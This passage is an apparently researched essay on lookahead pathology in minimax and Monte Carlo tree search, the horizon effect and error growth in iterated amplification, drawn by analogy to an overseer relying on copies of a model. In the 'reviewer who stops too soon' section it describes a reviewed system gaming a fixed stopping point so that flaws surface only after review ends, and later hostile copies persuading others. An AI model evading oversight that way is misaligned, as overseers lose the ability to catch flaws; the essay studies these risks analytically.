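The correction depends on siblings having different values, and minimax reduces those differences. With b moves per position, each level passes one of every b values up the tree and discards the rest. After a few levels, only values near the boundary are left. These can still be distinguished on a fine scale, but on a coarse one they may all fall into the two steps on either side of the boundary, and the upper part of the tree then behaves like Beal's model. This happens sooner when there are more moves per position.

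Luštrek measured how many distinct values were needed to prevent deeper search from making worse choices on average. Luštrek built six-level trees in which the values of related positions clustered together, then replaced some leaves with random values to vary how similar siblings were. In the table, "25% similar" means that 75% of the leaves were random.

| Moves per position | Independent siblings | 25% similar | Fully similar |
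|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 values | 7 values | 4 values |
| 5 | 34 values | 9 values | 5 values |
| 10 | 168 values | 12 values | 5 values |

When siblings are independent, the number of values an evaluation function needs to avoid pathology rises steeply with the branching factor. A chess position usually has 30 to 40 moves, and Luštrek says a chess program's evaluation function can return a few thousand values. That might not be enough if the requirement kept rising at the same rate. But a little similarity between siblings removes nearly all of the problem. Similarity is therefore the better explanation for chess, although near-miss errors are enough to prevent pathology in simpler trees. Luštrek could not explain why 25% similarity works almost as well as 100%.

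Searching deeper can also hurt at some depths and help at others within the same tree. In a tree with 16 levels, two moves per position and 52 distinct values, the share of root positions that the search misjudged rose until depth 4. It then fell with every extra level, but did not drop below its starting point until depth 15. The error stayed between about 14% and 16% throughout. Whether searching deeper appeared to help would therefore depend on whether someone tested only the first four depths or only the next ten.

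### Branching, similarity and granularity in real games

Nau and Luštrek eventually combined their work in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), written with Bratko, Gams and Austin Parker. The paper studied three factors together: the branching factor, local similarity, and granularity, which is the number of distinct values the evaluation function can return. It measured pathology as the share of correct decisions at one depth divided by the share one level deeper, so a figure above 1 means the extra level made decisions worse. In the simulated trees, pathology was more common and more severe when branching was high, granularity was low and siblings were dissimilar.

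They then looked for pathology in real games, and Zuckerman and colleagues report the figures. In two chess endgames, deeper search helped overall, but between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological. In the 8-puzzle, a single-player game of sliding eight numbered tiles into order on a three-by-three grid, 19.7% of positions were pathological. Kalah, with modified rules, was the first real game to show pathology consistently throughout play, once its branching factor was high enough. The researchers had fixed the length of the game, allowed empty moves so that every position had the same number of moves, and removed the extra turns that players can normally earn.

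These results weaken the claim that pathology exists only in invented games. They don't suggest that chess programs should search less, because deeper search helps in many more positions than it hurts. A program would do better still if it could identify the exceptions in advance.

The 8-puzzle also matters because it has no opponent, so pathology can occur without alternating maximums and minimums. An overseer's copies cooperating is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss the problem. Tavčar (2012), in *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, tested the same three factors in simulated one-player trees, with 10,000 trees for each combination of settings. Similarity between siblings had the largest effect, and when it was high, the branching factor and granularity made little difference. Tavčar also found less pathology in mazes whose neighbouring positions had more similar distances to the exit.

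Deeper search can also do harm for reasons unrelated to how a program combines scores. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a study of pathfinding that found some pathology in more than 90% of the problems it examined. Luštrek's work on pathfinding, which used maps from commercial computer games, found that pathology was common but not very strong. The timing of the searches was part of the cause. The program searched d steps ahead and then took d steps before searching again. Each shallow search was less accurate, but the program searched more often and could correct its course sooner.

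### Keeping the more reliable estimate

Zuckerman and colleagues tried to repair minimax by identifying where an extra level of search does harm. In the P-game calculation with a 10% error rate at the leaves, backing up one level raises the error rate to 19% in lost positions but lowers it in won positions, to 9% if one of the two moves wins and 1% if both do.

An extra level of search therefore helps unless the player to move has already lost. Any game that both players can win must contain lost positions, so Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that every interesting game has positions where searching deeper can make a score less reliable. They call these local pathologies. An extra level is not always harmful in a lost position, since the positions below it may be unusually easy to judge.

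Their method, error-minimizing minimax, stores an estimated error rate with each score. At every node, it compares the direct evaluation with the backed-up value and keeps the one with the lower error rate. For example, suppose you have two moves, each leading to a position where your opponent has two replies, and all direct evaluations have a 10% error rate. After one move, both replies seem to lose for your opponent, so the backed-up value has a 19% error rate. The direct evaluation also shows your opponent losing, but with an error rate of only 10%, so the method keeps the direct evaluation. After the other move, only one reply seems to win for your opponent. The backed-up value then has an error rate of 9%, so the method keeps it.

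You therefore appear to have a winning first move and a losing second move. The verdict that you can win is wrong only if the first judgment is wrong and the second is right, and the probability of that is 10% × 91%, or 9.1%. Ordinary minimax would have used 19% instead of 10%, for an error rate of 17.3%.

In a test on 5,000 binary P-games of 11 moves, with an artificial evaluation function that was wrong 20% of the time, the method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at a depth of 7. It also did better than minimax with a more natural evaluation function based on the proportion of winning squares. In N-games, where minimax already improves with depth, the two methods did about equally well with the natural function. In the modified kalah, the new method won more games than minimax at every depth tested.

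The method has two serious limitations. It requires an estimate of how often its evaluations are wrong, and in kalah the researchers found a workable figure (20%) by trial and error. It also assumes that errors are independent, although the researchers acknowledge that an evaluation function which misjudges one position will often misjudge the positions below it too. An overseer could follow the same rule by keeping a direct judgment whenever splitting the question would make the answer less reliable. But she would need to know both error rates, and her copies' shared errors would make the backed-up answer look more reliable than it is.

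### The horizon effect

Several years before Beal and Nau discovered pathology, Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named a different problem with depth in chess programs, the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he attributed it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule that decides where the search stops. If something decisive happens just after that point, the program's score does not include it.

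This can turn a correct judgment into a wrong one. Suppose the two sides have equal material, and White's queen can capture a pawn that another pawn protects. A program that only counts material, using the conventional values of 9 points for a queen and 1 for a pawn, correctly scores the position as level. If it searches one ply ahead, it finds that White wins a pawn, scores the position at +1 and plays the capture. If it searches two plies ahead, it finds that Black can take the queen, scores the capture at −8 and rejects it. The one-ply search was worse than no search because it stopped in the middle of an exchange.

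Longer sequences can produce stranger behaviour. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, reproduces a position from Berliner's doctoral thesis in which a black pawn attacks a white bishop at the edge of the board. If the bishop retreats, Black can trap it by advancing another pawn. A human player can see immediately that White will lose the bishop.

A program that searches three plies ahead and then follows any captures finds that it will lose the bishop, so it looks for something better. If White first pushes a pawn in the centre, Black can take it, and White can then retreat the bishop. These moves use up all three plies. Black's next move would be the pawn advance that traps the bishop, but the program doesn't examine it because it isn't a capture. White appears to lose only a pawn instead of a bishop, so the program sacrifices the pawn.

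On the next turn, the bishop is still in trouble. The program trades a rook for a less valuable piece because this again delays the bishop's loss beyond the end of its search. By the conventional piece values, White loses 1 point for the pawn, about 2 in the rook trade, and 3 for the bishop, a total of about 6 points instead of the 3 it would have lost by giving up the bishop at the start.

Friedel describes another position where Black can win easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s would instead have offered White four pawns in a row to delay losing the rook, and the game would have ended in a draw.

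A program that looked less far ahead might have avoided these mistakes, because it would not have seen the threat and so would not have made sacrifices to delay it. The danger arises when the program looks far enough ahead to see the threat but not far enough to see that delaying it is useless. In 1983, Friedel used this to trick a commercial chess computer that was playing Black. White could capture a black knight for free, but doing so would have left Black with an easy win. Friedel moved the white king away instead. The computer then gave up pawns to protect the knight, and Friedel got a draw. If the king had stayed close, the computer would have seen that the knight was lost, let White take it and won.

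### Searching until the position settles

The standard remedy is quiescence search. When a program reaches its normal depth limit, it checks whether the position is quiet, meaning that no capture or similar event is about to change the score sharply. If the position isn't quiet, the program searches only forcing moves, such as captures, until none remain, and then evaluates the position. In the queen example, a one-ply search with this extension would find Black's recapture and leave the pawn alone.

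Following only captures keeps the extra work small, but the program in Berliner's example failed because the move that trapped the bishop was a pawn advance that captured nothing. In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) argued that following captures was not enough, and that a program must search until every feature its evaluation function scores is stable. For example, if it gives points for the safety of the king, it should not stop in the middle of an attack on the king.

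Berliner also thought that the popular design for chess programs was near its limit, because the programs had barely improved between 1968 and 1973. The best searched about five plies. Berliner's own program used more chess knowledge to choose which moves to examine and regularly searched to ten plies, but it did not play very well overall. Faster computers and better search methods eventually did much of what Berliner had thought impossible. When Friedel returned to the rook position in 2020, a simple chess engine in a web browser won it with a thousandth of a second per move.

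The horizon effect and pathology can both make a deeper search choose worse, so someone who compared only two depths might confuse them. A horizon error occurs in a particular position because the search stopped before something was settled, and searching past that point corrects it. In a long P-game, choices tend to get worse over many levels, with no single event for the search to get past. The errors are spread across all the leaves, and minimax makes them more common as it combines them, so extending a few unsettled lines would not remove them.

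Fixing a horizon error can take more depth than it first appears to, because the program has to search past the loss and all the delaying moves it could play first. Each delaying move and its reply together take two plies, so the four pawn sacrifices in Friedel's example could hide the loss of the rook for eight more plies.

### A reviewer who stops too soon

A reviewer could make a similar mistake, although the chess research did not study human or AI reviewers. Suppose one of the reviewer's copies has to judge whether the load calculations for design A are sound. She checks the arithmetic, finds no errors and gives the calculations a 7, which is the score they deserve. With another hour, she notices that they assume waves of 3 metres, while an appendix records waves of 3.8 metres. Her time runs out and she lowers the score to a 3. Another 20 minutes would have shown her that the appendix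 describes a different stretch of coast. The extra hour made her judgment worse because it ended after she found an apparent problem but before she could check whether it was real.

Giving every copy more time would fix this but take a lot of computation. A reviewer's version of quiescence search would extend only the unsettled lines. A copy that had just found a serious discrepancy would either keep investigating it or report that the question was still open, and the overseer would not treat a provisional 3 as a final score. The rule would have the same weakness as it does in chess, since a copy that follows up only obvious discrepancies can still miss a flaw that nothing draws attention to.

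A system under review can also exploit a fixed stopping point. If the overseer always stops after three rounds of questions, the system can pass by answering each question with a reference to another document, so that the flaw would only appear in the fourth round. The system would not need to plan this, because training that rewarded whatever passed the review could favour such answers, much as the chess program's scoring favoured sacrifices that pushed the loss of the bishop beyond its search depth.

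## Monte Carlo tree search: the same failure when values are averaged

A single wrong score can mislead minimax because minimax passes extremes up the tree. Averaging reduces this effect, since one misread table counts for little among 20 scores. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, averages its scores, but more search can still make its choices worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) showed this in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* for UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), the most widely used version of the method.

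### How UCT searches

UCT builds its tree one position at a time by repeating four steps.

1. It starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't scored.
2. It adds that position to the tree.
3. It scores the position with an evaluation function, or plays random moves to the end of the game and uses the result.
4. It adds the score to the running average of every position on the path back to the root.

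When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

In step 1, UCT follows the move with the highest value of

average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the position after the move, and c is the exploration constant. (On the opponent's turns, it uses the opponent's scores.) The second term favours moves that the search has neglected. Suppose one move averages 0.6 after 80 visits and another averages 0.5 after 20. If c is 0.4, the totals are 0.696 and 0.692, and the search returns to the first move. If c is 1, they are 0.84 and 0.98, and it tries the second.

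The averages eventually approach the minimax values because the search visits the best replies more and more often, but this can be slow. Suppose the opponent has ten replies to your move, of which nine lose and one wins. Minimax scores your move 0. If UCT has visited each reply ten times and scored them all correctly, your move's average is 0.9, and 80 more visits to the winning reply only bring it down to 0.5.

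Chess has many positions like this. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, looked for traps, defined as moves that give the opponent a short forced win. At the 47th ply, roughly 12% of grandmaster games had a trap within easy reach. In one position, a six-ply minimax search was enough to expose the trap. UCT scored the losing move at −0.066 and the move it rated highest at −0.056, on a scale where a certain loss is −1. Even when UCT started from the trap itself and examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed, the score stayed above −0.15. UCT was spending nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the end of the forced win.

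The review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) also identifies averaging as the basic drawback of the plain method in games with many traps, and describes hybrids that add shallow minimax searches. But a search that keeps missing a trap only fails to improve. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT could choose well at first and then get worse.

### Games with few right moves

They invented a family of games for this, called critical win-loss games, in which every position is a win for one player or the other. If the player to move is losing, no move can change that, and the position is called a forced node. If the player to move is winning, the position is a choice node. One move, picked at random, is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. Every move therefore keeps the win when γ is 0, and only one does when γ is 1. The idea grew out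 of *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), in which Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman added such critical moves to P-games.

In this example game, each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. It is your turn, and you can win. The table shows how many positions are won for you after each of your two moves.

| Depth below the root | Positions after each move | Won after the good move | Won after the bad move | Difference in share |
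|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 32 | 22 | 21 | 0.031 |

The good move leads to exactly one more winning position at every level, but the number of positions doubles each time. At depth 6, the averages are 22 out of 32 and 21 out of 32, which are hard to tell apart. Minimax would still pick the good move from these scores, because they are all correct.

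The shares follow a simple recursion. At a choice node, the expected share of moves that keep the win is

k = 1 − γ + γ/b

which is 0.5 here. Let s be the share of positions at some level that are won for you. If it is your turn, the won positions are choice nodes and the lost ones are forced, so the share at the next level is k × s. If it is your opponent's turn, the roles are reversed, and the share of lost positions goes from 1 − s to k × (1 − s). Either way, the difference between two shares shrinks by a factor of k, so at depth d it is k^(d − 1).

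Nguyen and Ramanujan also give a direct formula for the share of wins at even depths below a choice node, but it contains a slip. As printed in both the published paper and the longer version, it gives a share of 1.5 at depth 0 in this example. The formula should be

k^(2d) + (1 − k^(2d)) / (1 + k)

for depth 2d, where the printed version has 2d + 2 as the second exponent. The corrected formula gives 1, 0.75 and 0.6875 at depths 0, 2 and 4, in agreement with the recursion. The slip doesn't affect their theorem, which depends only on the limit at great depth.

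### The theorem and its condition

The theorem concerns games with a critical rate of 1. It states that UCT with a budget of N positions will show lookahead pathology, even with a perfect evaluation function, if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N))

This condition is very restrictive. For a budget of 1,000 positions, c must be at least about 8,500, whereas Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman used 0.4 in chess because it worked best. When c is as large as 8,500, the scores no longer influence where the search goes. The search visits whichever move has had fewer visits and fills the tree level by level, so the deepest level, where the two moves look most alike, dominates each average.

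Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof, in the longer version, shows that the two averages approach each other. It doesn't explain why the search would then choose the wrong move, since the good move still has one extra win per level. The likely reason is that a search usually stops partway through a level. Suppose UCT has scored half of level 16 in the two-move game. The completed levels give the good move a lead of 15 wins. But each half-level contains about 16,000 positions, and the difference typically shifts by about 70 depending on which ones the search happens to have reached, so the choice is not much better than a coin toss.

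A small exploration constant isn't always safe either. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an older proof about a long chain of decisions in which leaving early gives a good reward but the best reward is at the far end. UCT can take an extremely long time to find that best reward, and the paper extends this result to the kind of search AlphaGo used. One proposed remedy was more exploration, but in critical win-loss games that can create a problem of its own.

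### What the experiments found

In practice, pathology appeared at much lower values of c than the theorem requires. The main experiments used games 50 levels deep, with 500 games for each combination of settings. The paper's accompanying code, *mcts lp*, lists branching factors of 2, 5 and 8 and critical rates of 0.9 and 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations with five exploration constants, and compared its accuracy at each budget with its accuracy after 10 iterations.

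To make the evaluation errors resemble those of a real program, they collected the scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives without searching, separately for winning and losing positions, and drew each score in their games from the matching collection. This made the sizes of the errors realistic, but the errors were still independent, which is unrealistic.

With a critical rate of 1, more search made UCT's choices worse at every branching factor and exploration constant tested. The result also held in games of 200 and 2,000 levels. At a rate of 0.9, the pathology was clearest with many moves per position and a high exploration constant, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. The recursion suggests why, since at depth 6 the good move's advantage in share is still 0.24 with a critical rate of 0.5 and two moves per position, but 0.00003 with a critical rate of 1 and eight moves.

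When Nguyen and Ramanujan replaced the noisy scores with true values, pathology remained only at high exploration constants. Averaging can therefore do harm by itself, but in an ordinary search it seems to do so only when the scores are also noisy. UCT also showed few signs of pathology in P-games, although these were small, with at most 20 levels. Minimax did badly in the critical win-loss games too, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more, even with a fine-grained evaluation function, which the earlier work on branching, similarity and granularity suggested would help.

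### How critical is chess?

To see whether such high critical rates occur in real games, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled chess positions after 10 and 36 plies from games with random moves and games with strong ones, about 20,000 for each of the four settings. They used a 20-ply Stockfish search to determine who was winning and 19-ply searches to determine which moves changed that.

Between 40% and 50% of positions had a critical rate above 0.9. After 36 plies, most positions had rates either below 0.1 or above 0.9. These figures probably overstate how easily a chess player can throw away a win, because they are based only on the sign of Stockfish's score. A move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counts as a losing mistake, even if the game is a draw either way.

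A high critical rate also doesn't prevent Monte Carlo tree search from working in chess, where programs that combine it with neural networks have reached superhuman strength. The networks guide which moves the search visits, so it proceeds very differently from the level-by-level pattern in the theorem. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether the pathology occurs outside invented games, and advised users to plot performance against search effort before relying on UCT.

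### Deeper search with learned evaluations

Modern programs usually learn their evaluation functions from experience, so the errors in those functions depend on that experience. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) gave an exact simulator to agents that already played Atari video games at a superhuman level. The agents used it to search ahead and choose the branch with the highest predicted total reward. In many games their scores fell, sometimes to the level of random play, and the largest drop came when they searched just one step ahead.

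The trouble came from moves that the agents rarely made in training. The agents estimated the results of those moves poorly, and taking a maximum favours estimates that are too high. In the game Breakout, the one-step search matched the agent's usual choice in only 18% of states. In Frostbite, which has 18 possible actions, it matched in 1.96%. Hallak and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the unfamiliar branches, based on how inconsistent the agent's estimates were from one step to the next. With this correction, scores rose steadily with depth, and a search of depth 4 often more than doubled the agent's original score.

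Search can favor options that a model overrates even when those options are familiar. *Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) used Monte Carlo tree search to choose teams of characters in the video game Heroes of the Storm, guided by a model trained on 1.9 million recorded team selections to predict the winner. Of the teams the search chose, 63% included a trio that human players had fielded together fewer than 25 times, compared with 5% of human teams. Yet on 260,539 later games, the model was no less accurate about rare teams than about common ones. It overrated the teams whose combinations it rated highest by about 1.45 percentage points, whether they were rare or not. In simulations where the true values were known, the model's errors lowered the search's win probability by 1.6 points. Forbidding rare trios lowered it more, by 2.2 to 2.7 points in most settings.

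In some games, deeper search helps. The backgammon program in *PureTD* (2026) had an error rate of 0.80 without lookahead, 0.40 with one ply and 0.29 with two. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, found that two kinds of learned evaluation both gained from deeper minimax search in Connect Four. They suggest that errors may partly cancel in games like this, because an overestimate for one player is an underestimate for the other one level up. If so, an overseer can't count on the same protection, because she, like the Atari agents, may take the best-looking option at every level, with no opponent to push the scores back down.

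Language models that search for solutions to mathematics problems show a milder version of this failure. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared searches guided by a learned scoring model with sampling many complete solutions. The guided searches were better at first but gained less from additional samples, and they could be about 5% behind by 32 samples. They fell further behind on harder problems and on unfamiliar ones.

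### When one judgment decides the question

Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem doesn't carry over to an overseer, whose questions rarely alternate between two opponents. But any average dilutes a single low score as more high scores are added. Suppose design A of the flood barrier deserves an 8 on every check, and design B deserves 8.5 on every check except one, where it gets a 0 because its foundations would fail. With four checks per design, B averages 6.4 and the reviewer correctly picks A. If she instead splits the problem into 20 checks, with still only one covering the foundations, B averages 8.1 and she picks the design that would collapse, even though all her copies answered correctly.

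Taking the lowest score would catch the problem with the foundations, but it brings back the weakness of minimax. If each check has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 20 checks will raise at least one against a sound design 64% of the time. The reviewer could instead send more copies to the check that could decide the question, as UCT does when it works well. If several of them confirm the 0, she should reject the design rather than average the 0 with the other scores. Rechecking will remove random false alarms but not errors that the copies share. She also has to recognise that the foundations are decisive, which may be hard if she sees only a list of 20 scores.

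## Iterated amplification: how errors pass up a tree of consulted copies

The reviewer has so far used her copies once, on one report. In iterated amplification, a model learns from the combined answers and then helps produce the next ones. An error at the bottom of the tree can therefore pass through many rounds before it reaches an answer that somebody acts on.

### One round of training

Christiano and colleagues start with an expert who can split up questions and a model that answers at random. Each round has four steps, which in practice run at the same time.

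1. The expert takes a question, puts several sub-questions to the model one after another, and writes a final answer after reading the replies.
2. A second model studies records of these sessions and learns to imitate the expert's part, which is choosing the sub-questions and combining the replies.
3. The imitation expert and the first model answer a large number of new questions together.
4. The first model trains on those questions and final answers until it can give similar answers straight away.

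At first the model's replies are useless, so the expert can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer these, and the expert can then answer questions that split into them. The model learns to answer those too, and so on. In each round the expert splits a question only once, because the model can already answer the sub-questions directly.

The researchers tested this on five artificial tasks, with a short program playing the expert. In one task, the goal is to find where one of 64 items ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times. To find its place after 50 shuffles, the expert asks where it is after 25, and then where an item starting there would be after 25 more. The second model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions from the expert, depending on the task. Training a model directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

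Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because an answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below. If the model were right 99% of the time about two or three shuffles, and each level needed two correct sub-answers, it would be right 98% of the time about four to seven shuffles but only 85% of the time about 32 to 63. The model was also always a little less accurate than the team it was imitating.

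The errors did not pile up like this in the experiments, and the model learned to solve all five tasks. It helped that questions at the bottom always got the correct answer, and that the problems grew larger only after the model could predict its training answers at least 85% of the time. Training probably also filtered out some random mistakes, since they have no pattern for a model to learn, but it would not filter out a mistake that the expert makes every time.

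### The ideal behind the training

With perfect imitation and infinitely many rounds, the model would answer every question exactly as the expert would if the expert could consult the model. Researchers call this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It closely resembles Ought's thought experiment about delegating to copies, but it has no set number of rounds and gives each copy, say, a day instead of 15 minutes. Some people use HCH to define what a person would conclude after thinking as carefully as possible, and others use it mainly as a target for training.

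HCH has no imitation errors, but it keeps all of the person's own errors. It also doesn't always have a unique answer. A table with an answer to every possible question counts as HCH if a person who could look things up in it would write the same answers again, and more than one table can pass that test. For example, if question A leads her to look up question B and repeat its answer, and B leads her to do the same with A, any answer works as long as both entries agree. A tree of limited depth avoids this because the people at the bottom have to answer without help, but a model that learns from answers it helped to produce isn't guaranteed to avoid it.

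### Ten sub-answers and three votes

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate how quickly errors could build up. Suppose the reviewer's verdict on a design rests on ten checks, her copies get each check wrong 1% of the time, and a single wrong check makes the verdict wrong. If the mistakes are independent, she is wrong 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time. If each check rests on ten smaller ones with the same 1% error rate, she is wrong 63% of the time, and with a third level she is almost certain to be wrong.

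The standard remedy is redundancy. Three copies answer each sub-question and the majority decides, so the sub-answer is wrong only if at least two copies are. If each copy errs independently with probability ε, this happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. At a 1% error rate that is 0.03%. In the literature on amplification, this is the core of "reliability amplification", and its purpose is to repair what splitting the question damages. With b sub-answers, the chance of a wrong verdict is

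1 − (1 − 3ε² + 2ε³)^b

and the result becomes the ε of the next level up. The table applies this with b = 10.

| Levels combined | One vote, 1% error | Three votes, 1% error | Three votes, 5% error | Five votes, 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 7% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 13% | 0.015% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 0.0002% | 39% | under 0.0001% |

With three votes and ten checks per verdict, adding levels makes a tree more reliable if its starting error rate is below about 3.5% (for example, 1%) and less reliable if it is above that (for example, 5%). This threshold is close to 1/(3b), where b is the number of checks per verdict, so with 100 checks, extra levels would help only if copies erred less than about 0.33% of the time. Using five votes raises the threshold for ten checks to about 11%.

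Redundancy requires many more copies, because every vote needs its own subtree. A tree with three levels of ten checks has 1,000 leaves with one vote per check and 27,000 with three.

### What it takes for copies to vote

A majority vote works easily when a question has one right answer, because the correct copies will agree on it, but many questions an overseer gets have a range of good answers. Suppose there are 99 good ways to reinforce a flood barrier and one disastrous way, and each copy picks one of the 100 at random. Three copies will usually propose three different plans. If they can't tell good plans from bad ones, no voting rule will bring the chance of disaster below 1%.

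Reliability amplification therefore has the three copies discuss the question, make one proposal each, and vote for every proposal they approve of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. If two sound copies can always recognise each other's proposals, the scheme fails only when two of the three are bad, and the failure rate falls from ε to a rate proportional to ε². If they recognise each other's proposals only slightly better than chance, the failure rate still falls, but by a much smaller factor.

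Plans with several steps are harder to choose by vote. Say the three copies each design a different inspection programme, and the vote picks the first step of one of them. Only the copy that designed that programme knows how to continue, so the other two can't take over if that copy goes wrong later. To avoid this, the copies would first have to write a shared plan that any of them could carry out.

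The discussion also takes time. A copy with one afternoon who spends an hour of it criticising two other proposals has an hour less for her own. Voting makes the team more reliable but somewhat less capable, while splitting the question makes it more capable but less reliable. Suppose a round of splitting adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, and a round of voting takes away Δ and divides the failure rate by R. The team can improve in both respects if

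Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, if splitting multiplies failures by 10 and voting only halves them, each round of splitting needs about 3.3 rounds of voting to bring failures back to their earlier level. Splitting must then add more than 3.3 times as much capability as one round of voting takes away. If voting instead reduces ε to a multiple of ε², the condition is easy to meet once ε is small, because R grows as ε shrinks. Nobody appears to have measured these four quantities for a real team of copies.

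The original argument was about copies that occasionally turn against the overseer, not copies that make honest mistakes. The arithmetic is much the same, except that a hostile copy cleverer than the other two could talk them into a bad choice. The chance that at least one of three copies is hostile is nearly 3ε, so consulting more copies adds risk if one hostile copy can persuade the rest.

### Mistakes in combining the answers

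The ten-check example assumed that nothing goes wrong after the copies have voted. In iterated amplification, the model also has to learn to reproduce the team's answers, and it does so imperfectly. Suppose that ten sub-answers with three votes each start at the same 1% error rate, and that imitation adds half a percentage point of error in every round. The error rate settles at about 0.6%. If imitation adds a full point instead, the rate rises to 3.0% after nine rounds, passes the tipping point in the tenth, and reaches 53% after the fourteenth. Measurements from only the first nine rounds would show a slow and apparently harmless increase. The error rate stays low only if imitation adds less than about 0.85 points per round.

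Random failures matter less if the team's judgment serves as a reward, as Christiano and colleagues expect it to in many important applications. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives a meaningless score 1% of the time. This can change the average reward for an action by at most 0.01, so a system that maximises average reward will still avoid anything much worse than the alternatives. A system trained to imitate the overseer would learn to give the bad answer some of the time. The protection depends on the failures being random. If the overseer always overrates one kind of bad work, a system trained on its scores will learn to produce that kind.

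There is an exact theory of trees in which any step can fail, although it deals with electronic components. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a computer could work reliably if each of its gates sometimes gave the wrong output. A gate takes a few yes-or-no inputs and produces one yes-or-no output. A formula is a tree of gates in which each output feeds only one other gate. If each gate independently flips its output with probability ε, errors enter at every level, including the levels that take majority votes to remove earlier errors.

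Consider a majority gate with three inputs, each wrong with probability a. Its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³)

Over many layers of majority votes, the error rate settles at 5.9% if the gates fail 5% of the time, 14.6% if they fail 10% of the time, and 31% if they fail 15% of the time. At a failure rate of 1/6, it reaches 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that no other use of three-input gates does better. If the gates fail less than 1/6 of the time, a suitable formula can compute any yes-or-no function with an error rate below a fixed limit under 50%, however large the formula is. At a failure rate of 1/6 or above, no formula can do this for functions that depend on enough inputs. With gates that fail 20% of the time, their bound implies that any formula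 for a function of 82 variables will be wrong at least 35% of the time on some input.

Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates*, extended the result to any odd number of inputs k. The threshold is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2))

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. Above this threshold, a noisy majority vote is less reliable than the votes that go into it. Even numbers of inputs are harder to analyse, but Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, settled the case of two.

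| Inputs per gate | Failure rate at which reliable computation becomes impossible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 27.1% |
| 21 | 36.5% |

If this carries over to overseers even roughly, depth alone does not make a tree of copies unreliable. The board-splitting games had no redundancy, so small errors grew at every level. A tree with correction levels can hold its error steady at any depth, provided each combining step is reliable enough and failures are independent. But each correction level triples the number of copies. Hajek and Weller note that when gates fail once in 1,000 times, von Neumann's method makes about 31% of the levels correction levels. A ten-level tree would have about three, so it would need 27 times as many copies.

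The result for formulas applies to the overseer only by analogy, and some of the differences count against her. The designer of a formula knows exactly which function it should compute and how often its gates fail, whereas an overseer doesn't know her copies' exact error rate. The proof that 1/6 is attainable depends on knowing the exact failure rate. If only an upper bound on that rate is known, the guarantee holds only up to about 8.4%, and Hajek and Weller left open whether it extends further.

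A copy has an advantage over a simple gate because it can say it doesn't know. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, gave two-input gates a third output that signals an error, and proved that reliable computation was then possible up to a failure rate of 1/6, compared with 8.9% for ordinary two-input gates. Part of the gain comes from their model of noise, in which a gate that should output yes or no, when it fails, gives the error signal half the time and the opposite answer the other half. A copy that is just as confident when it is wrong would lose that benefit. The program that played the expert for Christiano and colleagues similarly returned a question mark whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

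Tan and colleagues also studied gates whose outputs can take q values, all of them meaningful. A gate with very many inputs can tolerate a failure rate approaching 1 − 1/q, or 90% with ten possible answers, because the wrong answers are spread out and rarely outvote the right one. Gates with only three inputs don't get this benefit. The failure rate they are guaranteed to tolerate is still 1/6 (16.7%) with three possible answers, and it drops to 13.3% with five. The benefit also depends on wrong answers being spread evenly, whereas people and models often make the same tempting mistake.

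### Errors that all the copies share

All these thresholds assume that copies fail independently. Suppose instead that all the copies make a fraction c of their errors together. Voting can't remove these shared errors, but when errors are rare it removes nearly all the others, so each sub-answer is wrong with probability about c × ε. A verdict that rests on b sub-answers is then wrong with probability about b × c × ε. If b × c is greater than 1, this is higher than a single copy's error rate, ε, however many votes are added.

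The next table repeats the example of ten checks and three votes for different values of c. Both the table and the rule are illustrations, not published results about amplification.

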